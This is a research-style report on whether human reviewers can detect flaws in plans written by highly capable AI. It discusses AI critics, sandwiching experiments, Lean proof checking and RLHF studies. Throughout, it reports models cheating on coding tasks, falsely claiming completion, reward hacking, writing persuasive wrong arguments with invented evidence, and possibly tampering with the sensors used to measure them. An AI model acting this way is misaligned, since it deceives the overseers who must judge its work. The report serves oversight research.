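Bowkis and colleagues compare AI errors with human errors, but the laboratory rates already come largely from AI errors. In several of the experiments, people reviewed mistakes made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were both trained partly on human ratings. The measured miss rates may therefore already include some effect of optimising for approval, along with any effect of AI mistakes being unlike human ones. The rates understate the danger only if these effects are stronger in a superhuman planner, which is plausible but is an additional assumption.

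Bowkis and colleagues also say that many errors by current systems are relatively easy to catch. Their examples include Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Evaluators could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

The argument's largest limitation is that it applies only to plans whose failure people cannot correct in time. Bowkis and colleagues grant that in most domains, later research or real-world results expose the errors reviewers miss. They think alignment is different because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Yudkowsky likewise attributes nearly all the danger to having to succeed on the first critical try, and expects that people with unlimited retries would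 eventually learn what works.

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that correction is likely to work where people can run experiments or check formal proofs, because they have a good record of evaluating such research. Their record is much weaker in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue. Carlsmith places a large part of alignment research in the experimental category, which makes the outlook better than Bowkis and colleagues suggest, at least for research at the level of top human experts.

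This limitation applies more to the harm from missed flaws than to the miss rate. In the kidney programme, early trials would reveal a toxic dose, but the misleading blood marker would be discovered late. Regulators could then withdraw the drug, and later panels would know not to trust the marker.

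## The view that laboratory failure rates overstate the danger

People who think the laboratory rates overstate the danger argue that real review would look very different. In the experiments, nothing happened after participants gave their verdict, so there was no counterpart to the regulators who would withdraw the kidney drug or the later panels that would stop trusting its marker. People who hold this view also argue that judging a plan is easier than devising one, so reviewers could oversee a planner much more capable than they are.

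### Why judging a plan may be easier than making one

Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* partly in response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, but disagrees about how well people can check an AI system's work.

In online discussions, Christiano has said that recognising good work is easier than producing it in essentially every field. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can see that a new idea is important without being able to come up with it, even in areas that nobody has formalised yet. It is much easier to tell that quantum mechanics explains the evidence than it was to invent the theory. He thinks the same holds in fields with less objective standards, such as philosophy and alignment research, particularly if authors have to justify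 their proposals convincingly.

That condition moves work from the reviewer to the planner. The kidney panel can refuse to approve the programme until the planner shows that drugs of this type slow the disease when they lower the blood marker, so it does not have to discover for itself that the marker is misleading. An honest planner could not show this. But the panel would have to tell a sound justification from a merely persuasive one, and the programmers Kaufman and colleagues studied were more confident with flawed explanations than with none.

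Several of Christiano's examples come with further conditions. Judging software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can run the program and get clear explanations and good tests from its author. Judging a machine learning paper often takes more than the paper contains, such as the code or an independent replication. Checking can also be hard even when it is easier than producing. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues could run the code but left most of the silent defects unresolved.

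Wentworth objects that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would look good to a human reviewer are actually good, because being good is a complicated extra requirement. A system that searches for proposals that look good will therefore almost always find a bad one. Christiano replies that this argument would apply equally to proposals by human authors, and that it does not account for the reviewer's skill. Wentworth answers that human authors can observe their own thinking, whereas an AI might present a line of reasoning that it never followed.

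Christiano argues that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work. He thinks good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass when the review is long and equally well-informed critics point out holes. If he is right, experiments that last minutes test review under the conditions that most favour bad work. He doesn't estimate how long a review would have to be for good work to become the easier option, and he grants that the answer depends on the kind of work.

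### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

AI critics could help a great deal because finding a flaw is harder than confirming it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People who read the code unaided will miss many of its bugs. If a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes the code fail there, people only have to check that input. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, reported that people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms.

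A simple formula shows what a critic could be worth. Suppose it finds a share f of the flaws, reviewers confirm a share c of those, and they detect a share d of the rest by themselves. Then

detection rate = f × c + (1 − f) × d.

If reviewers detect 39% of flaws on their own, as in the programming study, adding a critic that finds 80% of flaws would raise detection to about 80%, assuming reviewers confirm 90% of the flaws it finds. If the critic finds only 30%, detection would be 54%. The rates for the critic and for confirmation are invented, and reviewers would probably detect less than 39% of the flaws the critic misses. Reviewers might also accept unfounded criticisms, which would raise the false alarm rate.

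Human ability mainly affects c, which may stay high even when the planner is superhuman. The share f depends on how the critic compares with the planner, and developers can improve both together. Christiano has suggested building the planner and its AI supervisor on the same underlying model and giving them the same data. The supervisor would then keep up with the planner but would be more likely to share its blind spots.

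Leike describes extending this method in levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks alone. For level-two tasks they need an assistant whose own work is at level one, and for level-three tasks they need a level-two assistant. Level-two review would screen out any research with a flaw that people could confirm once someone pointed it out. Leike admits that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistants, and that a system might learn to recognise tasks its reviewers cannot evaluate and behave differently on them.

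Recchia and colleagues gave their freelancers a list of points to research. The list did not improve accuracy, but it was a weak form of help because it included no claim that any particular step was wrong.

### What a panel has that a lone participant lacks

People already manage experts whose work they could not do themselves. Leike compares scalable oversight to running a company, where the person in charge has to judge everyone else's work. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison in *rohinmshah's Shortform*. Shah wants to hire the most competent people possible, including people more competent than Shah, because the work then tends to go better. One risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it, and Shah considers the risks more severe with AI.

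The kidney panel could do several things that a participant with ten minutes could not. One of its physicians might remember another drug that lowered the marker without helping patients, and warn the statisticians. The panel could ask a rival AI system to explain how the programme might fail, or test the marker against records from past trials. It could demand a simpler plan that measures kidney function directly, even if the trials take longer. It could approve only the first trial and decide about the second after seeing the results.

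Colleagues, rival reviewers and tests can all lower the miss rate. Demanding a simpler plan makes flaws easier to see but rules out good plans that have no simple version. Approving a plan in stages reduces the harm from missed flaws if they come to light in time, though the first review still misses just as many. If reviewers miss 61% of flawed plans and the first stage exposes half of those before they do damage, about 30% of flawed plans still do their full harm.

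How often people find a flaw in time depends on the work. When a coding agent deletes a test instead of fixing the program, its users notice because the program still does not work. A flawed bridge may stand for years before it collapses. The kidney programme is more like the bridge, unless the panel insists on measuring kidney function early.

Institutions are also unreliable. Leike suspects that people get worse at evaluating work as it involves more layers of judgement, and doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies succeed.

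### Proofs that people accept without reading them

Mathematics in 2026 is the best case for this view, because mathematicians now accept AI-written proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

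In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. They produced 13 million lines in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. One agent approved a false lemma, or intermediate claim, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The second agent's check saved wasted effort, but the final result did not depend on it, because Lean would have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

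Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, Axiom Math staff directed dozens of agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were substantial enough to need resolving. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one of these affected a major component of the proof, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved by another route.

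Human reviewers had mixed results in these two cases. Experts with months to work caught the gap in Wiles's proof, which supports the claim that people with enough time do much better than laboratory participants. But experts left the problems in the classification unresolved in print, though they had far longer than 20 minutes to find them.

Both projects translated proofs that people already had. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This result is closer to the work of a superhuman planner, because mathematicians had failed to settle the question. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians are confident in the proof because it was checked in Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted AI-written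 Lean proofs from Axiom, along with articles written by people.

A wider capability gap does little to weaken this kind of review, because the proof checker applies the same rules to every line no matter how clever the author is. People need to trust only the checker, but it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made a bogus proof appear valid.

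### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed but that is false, because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The version that Claude proved requires all three numbers to be positive, as Asher shows in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026).

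An expert would spot the mistake in Buzzard's example immediately. The formal statement of the classification is much harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases that fit none of the infinite families. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He writes that the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

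That evidence is good because many mistakes in the definitions would make the statement false, and nobody can prove a false statement. Plans have no such safeguard, because a planner can meet the wrong criterion of success. For example, the kidney drug does lower the blood marker, but a formal proof that the trial will show this would not establish that the drug helps patients.

Nobody can write a complete formal statement of what the kidney programme should achieve, either. Whether it slows the disease without unacceptable harm depends on how the body responds, which side effects appear and what patients will tolerate. Any formal statement would have to leave some of this out or assume the facts that the panel wants to check. Computers can still verify parts of the plan, such as the budget, the schedule and the code for the statistical analysis, but in this case all those parts are sound.

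Translating a plan into formal language would add another risk. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof written in ordinary language. The Lean check can therefore establish the theorem without showing that the written proof is correct. Such a mismatch would be more serious for a plan, because doctors and trial staff would carry out the written version.

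### What the view predicts

If this view is right, d′ should rise substantially when reviewers have capable critics, tests, colleagues and more time. The gain should also persist as planners improve, provided the critics improve too.

This is compatible with the opposing view's main prediction, that d′ will fall as planners improve while the reviewers' tools stay the same. The two sides disagree about what happens when planners and critics improve together, so an experiment that upgraded only the planner could not settle the dispute. The view that laboratory failure rates overstate the danger would lose much of its support if better tools and more time made little difference, or if the gains shrank with each new generation of planners and critics.

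The freelancers' results are some evidence against the view, since online research did not help them beat the model. But the freelancers had no colleagues or rival AI reviewer and could not try out an answer in stages, so the experiment did not test most of the institutional argument.

### When plans become too complex to check

Even if checking a plan is always easier than producing one, checking may become harder as plans grow more complex, until people can do neither. Leike accepts a version of this objection, and agreed in an online discussion that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written alignment proposals from those that only look good. Leike doubts that unaided reviewers could reliably reject the bad proposals, though they might be able to when the proposals come from the first systems that do useful alignment research. Leike is more optimistic about reviewers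 with AI assistance.

Leike also points out that reviewers need not recognise every good proposal, since an AI system can produce more. A panel can therefore be very strict, but this works only if it approves flawed plans far less often than sound ones. Suppose half of all plans are flawed and the panel rejects 90% of the sound ones. If it rejects 99.9% of the flawed ones, about 1% of the plans it approves are flawed, but that share rises to a third if it rejects only 95% of them.

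Cryptography shows how long it can take people to learn what to check for. Christiano thinks it is clearly easier to recognise a good encryption system than to design one. A critic replied that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks such a system must resist. The critic added that nobody can yet prove AES secure. Reviewers of a superhuman planner might need similar groundwork in every field where it proposed something new. Some arguments may also be so long that no critic can find the step that fails, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

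If planners improve gradually, people can use systems they can still check to develop ways of checking the next ones. But if the improvement is rapid, reviewers may approve a disastrous plan before they notice that they can no longer check the plans.

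## The view that only matched experiments can predict oversight

Other researchers think most existing miss rates come from the wrong situation, such as programmers checking short functions they could have written themselves. They do not predict whether reviewers of a superhuman planner would miss more or fewer flaws than laboratory participants. A predictive experiment would need a system that knows things its reviewers do not, reviewers who must rely on it anyway, and someone who can establish afterwards whether the reviewers were right.

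### How sandwiching works

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed running such an experiment with existing AI systems. GPT-3, a language model of the time, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to imitate a random internet user. People with less medical knowledge than the model would struggle to get its best advice, or to tell whether they had got it.

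Cotra suggested studying a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one example, people fluent in English and French first train a model to translate, which sets the standard. People who speak only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, then try to match that standard. The task must be one that no simple rule can score. Go would be a poor choice because the rules determine who won, so nobody needs to judge the moves.

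Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the full procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. They may use any method that doesn't rely on the experts or on anything the experts have already written. The experts examine the result only at the end of this loop, when they compare it with a model they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again, looking for methods that let non-experts succeed on the first attempt without hearing from the experts, since no expert could check a system that outperforms everyone.

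In a sandwiched version of the kidney review, biology students might judge drug programmes written by a model that knows more pharmacology than they do. Pharmacologists would then score the students' judgements.

### Why novices may be the right participants

Critics of laboratory studies often complain that the participants are amateurs, but people who favour sandwiching can see this as an advantage, because everyone is a novice compared with a superhuman planner. Bowman and colleagues draw this parallel directly. Their non-experts have many tools and a capable adviser they cannot fully trust, but no easy way to be sure that any decision is correct. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the people rating its work.

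On this view, whether someone is a novice depends on the system as well as the person, so researchers can turn capable people into novices by withholding something they need. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving people too little time or hiding some of the relevant facts from them.

However, the argument has a gap, because novices might miss more flaws than experts would even if both groups were equally far behind the system they were reviewing. The pharmacologists on the kidney panel might be unable to produce the planner's programme, but they would know how trials tend to fail and which claims deserve a second look. A layperson reviewing a model that knows as much as a medical student has neither that training nor the answer.

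Researchers could check this by comparing laypeople who review a student-level model with students who review a specialist-level one. If both groups had about the same sensitivity (d′), the capability gap would seem to matter more than the reviewers' own level, and novices could reasonably stand in for experts. If the students did much better, results from novices would be too pessimistic. The comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because nobody has a scale for showing that the two gaps are equal.

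### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried a simplified version of sandwiching with a chat assistant. One group answered multiple-choice questions from practice exams for school, university and professional students. Another group answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

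The researchers made three simplifications. Participants could talk to the assistant but not retrain it. An answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. No reviewer of a superhuman planner could expect that feedback.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% correct | 49% correct |
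| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant did better on both tasks than people alone or the assistant alone. The result was encouraging in 2022, but the assistant was weak by later standards. When the researchers asked it the exam questions directly, it got 43% of them wrong.

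Even then, the combined vote was a poor guide to when the participants were right. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

The results cover only eight people. Each group had five members, but Bowman and colleagues left out one from each who had done very well without help. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the reading questions, both higher than the assistant's best score. The researchers thought the two were unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading. Excluding them fit the design, since they were not novices compared with this assistant, but the researchers acknowledge that it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

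### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Participants said they had cross-examined the assistant by asking the same question in several ways or restarting the conversation to see whether its answers changed. If these methods explained their success, reviewers might use them on more capable systems. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found signs that participants may have used a simpler strategy on the exam questions, giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the assistant's.

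Participants did best on exam questions for which they never consulted the assistant. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found a larger difference, 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones, in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

These figures don't prove that cross-examination was useless. People probably ask more about hard questions, so long conversations would go with wrong answers even if each message helped a little. But a rough calculation shows that the simpler strategy could have produced the whole gain. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and accepts the model's answer to the rest, on which it is right with probability m. Then

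accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m.

Participants working alone scored 57% on questions with four options. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 43% of the answers. The assistant also scored 57% when asked directly. The formula gives an accuracy of about 76%, close to the 75% that Bowman and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the assistant did equally well on the questions people knew and those they did not.

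Under the same assumption, the person adds k × (1 − m) to the model's own score. That is about 18 percentage points for the 2022 assistant, but only about 2 for a model that is right 95% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a better model's remaining errors would tend to fall on questions that people also find hard. Reviewers can add nothing this way once the model correctly answers every question they could answer themselves. When Recchia and colleagues used questions that few participants could answer unaided, the participants did no better than the model.

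In that case, the kidney panel would catch only the errors that some member already knew to be errors. It would notice a toxic dose of a familiar compound but accept the planner's claims about anything new, including the blood marker.

In the reading task, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation and whether the answer was right. Participants had not read the story, so they could not know the answer in advance. Many checked the assistant's claims by asking for a quotation and then looking it up in the text. This is a more hopeful precedent for plan review, though such checking helps only with flaws that show up in documents the panel can search.

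### How closely an experiment has to resemble its target

Psychologists have long argued about whether an experiment must look like the situation it is supposed to explain. Mook (1983) thought researchers dismissed too many experiments for being artificial. Experimenters often are not trying to predict behaviour elsewhere. They may want to test a theory's prediction about the laboratory, or to show that something can happen even if it rarely does.

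Several studies of error detection can test theories about oversight even though their tasks differ from it. One theory is that people can correct a more knowledgeable model if they have enough time, money and a search engine. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had all three but did not outscore GPT-4. This counts against the theory, even though a panel approving plans would not be translating Lojban. The same experiment shows that doing research can make people more confident in a wrong answer. Neither finding establishes how often a panel of specialists would fail in either way.

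Predicting how often people will detect errors requires a different kind of design. According to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022), Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who wrote about this problem in the 1950s, accused his colleagues of a double standard because they chose participants carefully so that they could generalise to other people, but generalised to other conditions without any such justification. Adding a thousand participants to the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, would have revealed little about defects other than the few the researchers planted. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as they sample people, but no superhuman plans for drug development exist yet to sample from.

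An experimenter therefore has to decide which features of the situation matter. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that results depend less on whether a laboratory looks realistic than on what participants take the situation to mean. This suggests that participants' expectations may matter more than whether the plan runs to 300 pages. Recchia and colleagues point out that in some earlier experiments an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it gave poor results. The kidney panel, by contrast, would review a planner with a long record of success. Recchia and colleagues came closer to the panel's situation by telling participants that the model was usually right.

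### How well laboratory results have transferred

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) examined whether laboratory results hold up in the field. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, they compared effects from laboratory and field studies of 38 topics, including aggression, leadership style and memory. They found considerable agreement and concluded that laboratory research in psychology had generally produced truths rather than trivialities.

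*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the analysis of laboratory and field results with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses and found large differences between subfields. Laboratory results from industrial–organisational psychology, the study of people at work, predicted field results most reliably. Effects from social psychology laboratories changed sign most often, meaning that something helpful in the laboratory was harmful in the field, or the reverse. According to The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society publication, this is partly because social psychology has many small effects, which need only a small shift to change direction.

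It is unclear which of these records applies to plan review. The panel is doing a job, which suggests the psychology of work, the more reliable subfield, but it is also responding to a persuasive adviser, which is closer to social psychology. Even within the psychology of work, laboratory studies of performance evaluation transferred less well than studies of other topics, according to The Psychologist, and performance evaluation is probably the topic closest to judging a plan.

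Even a strong correlation between laboratory and field results across topics would not justify applying a laboratory figure to the field. If every effect were exactly half as large in the field, the correlation would be perfect, yet every laboratory figure would be double the field figure. These comparisons also concern effects, which are easier to generalise than a single group's miss rate. They therefore better support predicting that a critic will help a panel than predicting that the panel will miss 61% of flaws.

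### Where the analogy fails

A sandwiching experiment can match the reviewer's ignorance, but the system under review may still differ in kind from a superhuman planner. A reader of Cotra's post observed that people have faced a version of the problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who doesn't know the law relies on a lawyer to write a contract, though the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants it to achieve. The reader doubted that anyone had found a good solution, and expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract.

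Businesses nevertheless hire lawyers all the time. This is safe partly because clients read the work carefully, and partly because lawyers can lose their licence or their reputation. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make delegating to people tolerably safe. They add that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unexpected ways.

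Bowman's participants learned to trust the assistant on historical facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, a pattern they would hardly expect in a human expert. Another model with the same overall score might have had quite different weaknesses. If reviewers succeed by learning where a particular system goes wrong, an experiment that matches only the size of the capability gap is not enough to predict oversight. Reviewers would have to learn the weaknesses of each new system, and with a superhuman planner they might have no known correct answers to learn from.

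The more basic problem is the lack of an answer key. Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and by definition no human expert is better than a superhuman planner. Experts who are better than the best systems are already scarce in some fields, such as mathematics, where AI agents have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Cotra anticipated this and argued that most of the research could happen while experts still outperformed the models. If the same methods worked in several fields and for people of varying ability, Cotra saw no reason for them to stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That is plausible for a small step, but it is much weaker support for relying on the methods with a planner far beyond the best experts, whose plans may depend on ideas that no one in the experiments had to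 evaluate.

Cotra also suggested ways to check a system without better experts. Researchers could give laypeople and specialists the same AI assistance and see whether both groups train the model to behave the same way. If the assistance were good enough, the specialists' extra knowledge should make little difference. But the groups could also agree because the assistance had misled them both. Researchers could also use hindsight, for example by comparing a model trained on analysts' judgements of stocks with one trained on how the stocks performed over the following year. Cotra was wary of relying on outcomes in the long run, because a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure them.

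## Whether flaws shaped by training against reviewers are harder to catch

Most experiments, including sandwiching studies, test people on natural or planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimised errors, which have survived training or selection for approval, to be harder to catch. Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen, and a few experiments have tested this prediction on people.

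### How repeated review changes the flaws that remain

Suppose 5% of a planner's flaws are invisible to reviewers, who catch each of the others 80% of the time. Out of 100 flaws, reviewers catch 76 and miss 24. Five of those 24 are invisible, so a second review catches only 80% of the other 19, or about 15 of the 24 (63%).

In general, if v is the invisible share and p is the chance of catching a visible flaw, then among flaws that have survived n reviews

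detection rate = p(1 − v)(1 − p)ⁿ / [v + (1 − v)(1 − p)ⁿ].

| Reviews survived | Flaws left of the original 100 | Invisible share | Detection rate at the next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 24 | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 8.8 | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 87% | 11% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in the first and last rows. An experimenter who tested them on fresh flaws would measure 76%, but that figure would be badly wrong for flaws that survive three reviews.

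The calculation assumes that reviewers learn nothing between reviews, that fixing one flaw never introduces another, and that a visible flaw missed by one reviewer is no harder for the next to catch. Dividing flaws into visible and invisible is a simplification, but any variation in difficulty would produce some decline, because reviewers tend to remove the easier flaws first.

Even so, three reviews leave only about 6 of the original 100 flaws. Training can have worse results than repeated review because it changes the plans the planner produces, which can make some kinds of flaw more common.

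Suppose that in each round of training, every type of plan becomes more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers approve it. If they approve 90% of both sound plans and plans with invisible flaws, the ratio between them stays the same. But if some flawed plans look slightly better than sound ones, reviewers might approve 99% of them. Starting from one such plan for every 80 sound ones, these flawed plans would make up about 59% of the total after 50 rounds.

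Training for approval is therefore most dangerous where a flawed plan can look better than a sound one. The kidney programme may be such a case, because using the blood marker allows a more attractive schedule than measuring kidney function directly.

### Training models on human-style approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In RLHF, people usually rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to score well with the reward model.

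The researchers used two small language models. One answered questions about stories roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. For the stories, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because human reviewers in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

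Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading-comprehension answer and could consult the story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an output came from a model before or after the training.

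Wen and colleagues report a "false positive rate", the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved, which is the miss rate in this report's terms. They calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions could not explain the result. They counted "not sure" responses as not approving.

| Task and source of reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training | All mistaken verdicts, before and after |
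|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After the models' training, the miss rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task, while the models became hardly any more accurate. Reviewers put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on answers to the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

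Reviewers had become worse at telling good work from bad. If they had only become more lenient, they would have approved more correct work too. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 per 100 outputs and mistaken verdicts by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, almost all the extra approvals went to wrong ones. On the same assumption, reviewers of the reading model trained on judgements of similar arguments approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones per 100 outputs.

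Their written explanations suggest why. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs began to pass every test reviewers wrote, and their tangled structure made them hard to check by reading. In one case, a trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test set but got past its reviewer. The program the model wrote before training passed 58%, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

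As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct, using the real answers and the full set of tests. The miss rate rose much less for these models, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### The dispute over the missing stories

The reading results depend on a reward that could not identify correct answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found from the code that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could only score whether an argument sounded right. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to settle the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. A model that cannot find the right answer can gain reward only by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models answered with the same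 letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. They no longer saw the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, which is a form of reward hacking. They ran this test only on the reading task with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human study.

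It is less clear which change removed the reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. This fits poorly with their statement that missing information was entirely responsible for it. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, which suggests the original result was fragile for reasons nobody has isolated.

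The programming result has had less scrutiny. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics did not rerun this part, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replied that they had meant to study flawed supervision. Human raters with little time cannot check a long source for every answer, and many developers shorten texts to save computing power. The team had not prompted the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception, and they still described the result as unintended.

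The critique weakens the claim about ordinary training more than it weakens the measurements of human reviewers. The reviewers had the stories, yet they approved more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded plausible arguments. This is evidence that such training can produce errors that are harder to catch, but it is little evidence of how often normal RLHF does so.

The reward model's lack of information is fairly realistic for plan review. Experts who rate drug programmes before any trial cannot tell whether the blood marker tracks the disease, so their ratings would reward plans that seem likely to work. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, supports the general concern by proving that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when raters see only part of what happened.

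The trained model's ignorance is much less realistic. A superhuman planner would know more than its reviewers, so it could often win approval by being right, which Wen's reading model usually could not do. Being able to produce sound plans would help only to the extent that those plans also look better to the reviewers.

### Training for correctness can also make work hard to check

A model's work can become harder to review even when the model isn't rewarded for reviewers' approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

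Here reviewers are confused rather than persuaded, so a strict panel could guard against the problem by rejecting unclear plans. In the check by Wen and colleagues, the reading model trained only to choose correct answers gave unconvincing explanations, and reviewers tended to answer that they were unsure.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier rated highly. The larger model's solutions had to be correct when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. In each new round, they retrained the verifier on examples that included solutions from earlier rounds.

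By the end of this training, people judged the model's helpful solutions about as accurately as those it had produced beforehand, though it now solved many more problems. The model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. In the main study, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, so the result is well supported for simple mathematics under severe time pressure. It shows that training against a reviewer can make work easier to check when the reward also depends on the right answer, which nobody would have for a superhuman planner's most original plans.

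The sneaky solutions are more relevant to this question, but the evidence from them is weak. In a pilot study, ten people became less accurate at judging these solutions from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the trend, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. In the same pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly on solutions from a model trained only to satisfy the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct.

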